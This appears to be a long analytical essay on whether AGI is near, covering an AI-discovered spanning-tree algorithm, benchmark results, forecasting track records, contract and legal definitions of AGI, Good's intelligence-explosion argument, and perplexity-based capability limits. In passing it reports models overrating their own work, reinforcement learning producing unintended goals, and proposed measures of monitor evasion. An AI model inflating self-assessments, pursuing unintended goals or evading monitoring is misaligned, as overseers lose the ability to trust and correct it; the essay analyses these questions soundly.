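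We know most about what the AI contributed in the third case. Suppose you want to connect a thousand towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and you have a price for each possible link. The cheapest network is called a minimum spanning tree. One simple way to find it is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive and build each one unless it joins two towns that are already connected. But sorting the links by price takes time that grows faster than the number of links. Ideally, the running time would grow only in proportion to the number of links, since any method has to look at every price at least once. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method that achieves this by making random choices. For decades, nobody knew whether a general method could match that speed without randomness.

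On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method. They wrote, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the work. The method probably won't save cable companies much time, because older methods were already nearly as fast, but the AI supplied the part of the work that people usually call creative.

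Astra may have combined ideas that other people had published, as a skeptic could object, but human mathematicians do this too, and Marcus's word "imitators" suggests something much less impressive. A better objection is that mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a proof is either right or wrong and a machine can often check it. This may help explain why AI found a new algorithm but did so badly at inventing a training method, where testing each idea takes a costly experiment.

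### Sixteen right answers in a row

Marcus also says that AI systems "do stupid things all the time". His examples include models that can't label the parts of an elephant and models that draw five hands when asked for three.

The most careful recent test of this complaint is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The Google researchers wanted questions that people find easy and AI gets wrong. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then answered each question without tools, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three were right. The final exam has 136 questions, each with three close variants, for a total of 544.

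The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then gave a model credit for a question only if it answered all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. By this stricter standard, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

Some drop is inevitable. If a model had an independent 2% chance of getting each answer wrong, it would get 16 in a row right only

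0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72%

of the time. The best models beat this because their mistakes cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time.

People got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer 16 times. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their mistakes probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but this exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best AI.

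The skeptics have a stronger case about the kinds of mistakes models make. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. People did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and verbal ones, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. More reasoning helped little on the visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its score under the strict standard rose by 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

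In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing the detail that the researchers had changed. This is close to what Marcus has been saying since 1998, that these systems often go wrong when a problem differs from what they were trained on. The 8% is approximate because an AI model sorted the mistakes by cause.

A harder visual test gave much worse results. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 did best, solving nine (about 11%), while three people averaged 96%. These models are older than the top scorers on Humanity's First Exam, so the gap may have narrowed since.

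### Good scores and unfinished work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

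On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which would be a problem for any company hoping to use AI to check the work of other AI systems.

These are some of the best results for the skeptics, because they come from the newest models and from work that somebody needed done. But they don't show that AI is useless at this work, since an assistant that does 82% of what you need may save you a lot of time, as long as you can spot what it missed.

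### Claims that nobody can settle yet

Becker said in April 2025 that AGI would not arrive "in a meaningful way" within four years. That prediction is still open because the four years run until early 2029.

Some of his other claims have no deadline. In February 2026 he said of the Singularity that "it's never going to happen", according to Radical Candor's *AI Gods, Space Empires, and the Stories Tech Uses to Justify Power*. Later events could disprove that claim but not prove it. On StarTalk he went further and called the idea of a godlike AGI under the control of billionaires "incoherent". If he is right, no experiment could test the idea, and we would have to examine the idea itself.

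He was more careful on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in March 2026. He allowed that someone might conceivably build a machine that does, says and even feels everything people do, but he didn't think it would be "anything like our modern computers". He admitted that he couldn't prove mathematically that a computer can't do everything a human does, but he found it hard to believe that something so much less complex than a brain and a body could.

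Yann LeCun and Marcus both argue that language models are not enough to reach AGI, as *The Better AI Gets, the Further We Seem from AGI* reports. This claim is hard to test because "language model" no longer has a clear boundary. Developers now train these models to reason, process images and use other software. If such a system became AGI, LeCun and Marcus could credit the additions, while OpenAI could say that its language models had reached AGI. To make the claim testable, LeCun and Marcus would need to specify which additions a system can have and still count as a language model.

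The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar claim in his September 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that AI will work out the missing steps for itself, and Epoch's October test gives him some support. But his statement that we have "no idea" how to build such a machine conflicts with his statement that we are "many, many key technical innovations away", because if we have no idea how to build it, we can't know how many innovations it will take. One reader commented that the leading models had gone from less than 2% on the ARC-AGI-3 games to solving them within the year.

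Optimists make claims like this too. In April 2026 Greg Brockman said that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, which nobody can check without a scale on which AGI is 100%. He also said AGI would clearly arrive within the next couple of years, and five months later he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

### Kurzweil's record

In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86% accurate, and Becker notes that some independent estimates have been much lower. The score depends on which predictions you count and how generously you read them. *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses these:

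| Kurzweil's forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a computer beats the best humans at chess | 2000 | right: it happened in 1997 |
| drones are common in war | 2009 | right |
| personal computers match the brain | about 2020 | wrong: ordinary ones were still about 100 times too slow by his lowest estimate |
| technology restores him to a biological age of 40 | 2024 | wrong |
| scans from inside the brain show everything relevant about how it works | 2020s | no sign of it |
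| nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | no sign of it |
| AI can do everything any human can | 2029 | open |
| medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy every year | 2029 | open |
| people merge with AI in the Singularity | 2045 | open |

His successful predictions are mostly about computers and his failed ones mostly about bodies and materials, so an overall percentage isn't very informative. His record on computers is respectable and more relevant to his forecast for AI in 2029, but some of those successes were fairly easy to predict. For example, a computer had already beaten a chess grandmaster by 1990, when he made his prediction about chess.

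Other optimists have also missed their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. A podcast from Pomona College (2025) quotes Elon Musk as predicting in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. It also quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI might be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields "as early as 2026". AI's mathematical results in 2026 support Amodei's prediction, while Epoch's test of real work is evidence against it. The prediction can't be judged wrong yet, because "as early as" allows for a later date.

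### What does a wrong forecast tell us about the argument?

A forecast usually combines an argument with assumptions about money, methods and timing. If it fails, we know that the argument or at least one of the assumptions was wrong, but not which.

Kurzweil expected AI's software to come from brain scans, but it came from training. If AI can do everything people can by 2029, he will have been right about the date and wrong about how it would happen. He also forecast weight-loss drugs based on RNA. Effective weight-loss drugs did arrive, but they work by imitating a hormone.

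Becker told Computer Says Maybe that reproducing everything the brain does would require modeling it at the level of molecules, and that no computer could handle that many molecules. He may be completely right about what it would take to copy a brain. But GPT-6.2 Astra found the new spanning tree algorithm without modeling any neurons, so at least some abilities that once required a human brain don't require a copy of one.

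A forecast can also come true without proving the argument behind it. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users were disappointed when it came out in 2025. He took this as evidence that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains. Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer known for arguing that more computing power works best in the long run, came to agree with him about the limits of language models. But AI continued to improve quickly over the next year. Marcus may have been right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but progress didn't have to stall, because developers could also change their methods.

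It helps to ask what each skeptical claim ruled out. If language models could only imitate, they couldn't find a new solution to a decades-old problem, but GPT-6.2 Astra found one. The claim that language models make mistakes people wouldn't is compatible with that result, and the newest models still miscount coffee mugs.

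## Do contracts, laws and warnings of catastrophe need a definition of AGI?

For several years OpenAI's most important contract depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and got a license to use its technology. The license didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The board had only the definition in OpenAI's charter to guide it, which uses the vague phrase "most economically valuable work". So OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's rights by interpreting a phrase whose meaning nobody agreed on.

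The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a more exact test in 2023, the one Hanna and Bender mention. A system would count as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit.

### From profits to a panel to a date

The profit test is a poor definition of AGI. A program that only picked stocks might make $100 billion, and a system that could do every job on Earth might earn little profit if five companies sold equally good systems and competed on price.

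But the test was a reasonable contract clause, and it would have worked the same without the term "AGI". The figure was reportedly about what OpenAI's early investors could claim in total, so Microsoft would lose its rights only once a system could earn enough to pay them.

In October 2025 the companies replaced the test with a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

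Courts often handle vague words this way. A jury decides whether a driver took "reasonable care" without being given a formula. But a jury gets instructions from a judge, who can draw on many earlier cases. The companies' announcement gave no criteria for the panel, so the verdict might have depended on who sat on it. For example, Agüera y Arcas would have said years ago that AGI had been achieved, while Bach would still say it hasn't.

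The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the total is capped. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, but the payments didn't depend on whether he was right. Both companies wanted to know how much OpenAI would pay and for how long, and they could settle that with a cap and a date, without a theory of intelligence.

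### A spam filter is superintelligent

US federal agencies have an official definition of superintelligence. In September 2026 President Trump ordered them to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order, as quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), defines the new term as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. That statute covers any machine that works toward goals people have set and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

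A spam filter does that, and so does a program that reads postcodes. Under the order, narrow AI is superintelligence.

This does little harm as long as the order only changes what agencies call things, but it would matter if a law used the term to decide what to penalize. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and a ban that used the order's definition would outlaw spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to keep the term for models near "the high bar of super intelligence", but he didn't say how high that bar is. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November, and Giella was still quoting the original definition in December.

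In the defense act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI that must write policy on advanced AI and AGI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. ETO, a technology research group, says the committee's remit includes systems "approaching" AGI, which is even vaguer than AGI itself. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

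A planning committee can work with a vague term because it loses little by starting too early, but a company that might lose its license, or a developer who might go to prison, needs to know exactly what the term covers.

Lawmakers who wanted to impose duties on AI developers have mostly used criteria other than AGI, such as computing operations and casualties, which can be counted without defining intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose" models, which show "significant generality" and can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition doesn't require a model to be as good as a person, though it sounds a lot like AGI. The Act adds stricter duties for the most capable models, and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a computing threshold, and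 it defines a catastrophic risk partly by the damage, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident.

Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, because a developer who finds a better training method can build a more capable model without crossing the threshold. But a company can tell in advance whether it will cross a computing threshold, and no definition of AGI in use lets it do the same.

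### Good's argument

Most warnings of catastrophe from superintelligence owe something to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good was hopeful as well as worried, and he began by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. His argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
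2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

He concluded that the machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who fear a catastrophe doubt that it would be that docile.

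Becker and David Thorstad object that without a measure of intelligence, it is unclear what it means for intelligence to grow. This objection doesn't apply to the first three steps, because Good's definition only compares the machine with people, one activity at a time. We can say that one chess player is better than another without saying how much better.

The objection is much stronger against the last step. Suppose the first machine's successor is 10 points better than it, the next is 5 points better than that, the next 2.5, and so on. The machines will improve forever, but their total gain will never reach 20 points. If the gains are 10, 20, 40 and so on, there is an explosion. Each machine is better than the last in both cases, so you can't tell which will happen without knowing what the points measure.

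### Restating it without "intelligence"

Defenders of the argument can reply by naming an ability that has a unit of measurement. AI research is the obvious choice because the loop depends on it. If a piece of research would take people a year and takes an AI six months, the AI is twice as fast. That doubling is meaningful whether or not there is a g factor.

Suppose AI does all the research, and it takes 12 months to double the speed of research for the first time. The second doubling will probably be harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If each doubling takes d times as much work as the one before, then the time needed for doubling number n is

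12 × (d ÷ 2)^(n − 1) months

The 2 is there because the researchers are twice as fast each time.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same (d = 1) | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| half as much again (d = 1.5) | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| twice as much (d = 2) | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| three times as much (d = 3) | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

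Progress speeds up if d is below 2 and slows down if it is above 2. So the restated claim is clear enough that it could be false, which is what Becker and Thorstad were asking for.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, and Moore's law is the standard example. Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last. Diminishing returns of that size wouldn't stop an explosion. AI research may be different, since doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't make the chip's designers twice as fast. But anyone who uses this argument to refute Good has to show how much harder ideas get to find.

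Bottlenecks also limit how far the table applies. If the need to run experiments limits research to five times its original speed, that speed could double twice but not a third time, unless the AI learned the same things from fewer experiments. In Epoch AI's October test, models couldn't match a recent human invention in AI research, so the table's assumption that AI does all the research doesn't hold yet.

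The restated argument also needs more premises. Good's machine was by definition better than people at everything, including planning, persuasion and hacking. A machine that is superb at AI research might not be. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to argue separately that such a machine would gain dangerous abilities, that it or its owners would use them to do harm, and that nobody could stop them. Chalmers similarly saw that an increase in his ability G does not guarantee an increase in ability H.

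Some of these links are fairly plausible. AI research involves a lot of programming, and someone who is very good at programming can more easily learn to break into computers. But each link needs its own evidence, and the claim that the system will be superintelligent can no longer serve as that evidence.

But the warning doesn't depend on every step of the argument. One dangerous ability may be enough for a disaster, and a system could have it while failing at half the things people do. Someone worried about that kind of disaster would be wrong to wait for AGI before acting.

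### One ability at a time

AI companies' safety policies mostly follow this approach. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models separately on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and improving AI. The top rating, "Critical", is for abilities that could open new ways of causing severe harm. A model can get it in one area and not in the others.

OpenAI gave its recent Astra models a "Critical" rating for cyberattacks without having to decide whether they were AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra still miscounts coffee mugs. That error is relevant to whether it can do everything people can, but it hardly matters to someone running a company network.

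One weakness of thresholds like these is that somebody has to think of the dangerous ability first and build a test for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to appear soon but says he doesn't know what they will be, or whether anyone is testing for them. The risk of missing such abilities is the best reason to want a general measure after all.

### Perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its score depends on the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

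log-perplexity = −(sum of ln p over all the tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

A lower score is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a log-perplexity of 2.3, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Undoing the logarithm of the second score gives a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as a coin toss for each token.

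Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a huge amount of text. This is equivalent to compressing the text, because a good predictor can give likely words short codes, as Morse code does with a single dot for E. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor what AI does.

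Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30, 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that they call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and notes that they don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

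Perplexity can show that one model predicts text better than another, but it can't show how far beyond people a model is, because no point on the scale corresponds to human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it could barely write a working program.

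OpenAI's scores also measure something narrower than "model IQ". Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that the company tested 13 models on text from its own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically assigns to the right token therefore grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits it used little test text.

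Comparing scores across companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in the formula is −84 for both. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, the first scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.56, which makes the second look far more advanced. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared text that none of their models had trained on.

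### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), four days after Altman and Brockman. He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The biggest problem is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than o3 but a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more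 capable o3.

OpenAI's figures support him. Thezvi notes that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more.

Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat a limit by changing its training to make the perplexity score worse without making the model weaker. An honest company would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn to pursue goals nobody intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks in this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents.

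Pachocki could fairly answer that he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The disagreement is then about how much weight perplexity should get. Perplexity is well defined, but nobody has established which abilities appear at which score, and a limit is useful only if it takes effect before dangerous abilities appear.

Kaplan would add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The restated version of Good's argument depends on the last of these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking something close to it, the share of AI research that AI itself performs. But that share can be high while the speedup is small, for example if AI writes nearly all of a company's code and the researchers still spend most of their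 time waiting for experiments.

METR, an outside group, tried to assess the speedup directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers go faster.
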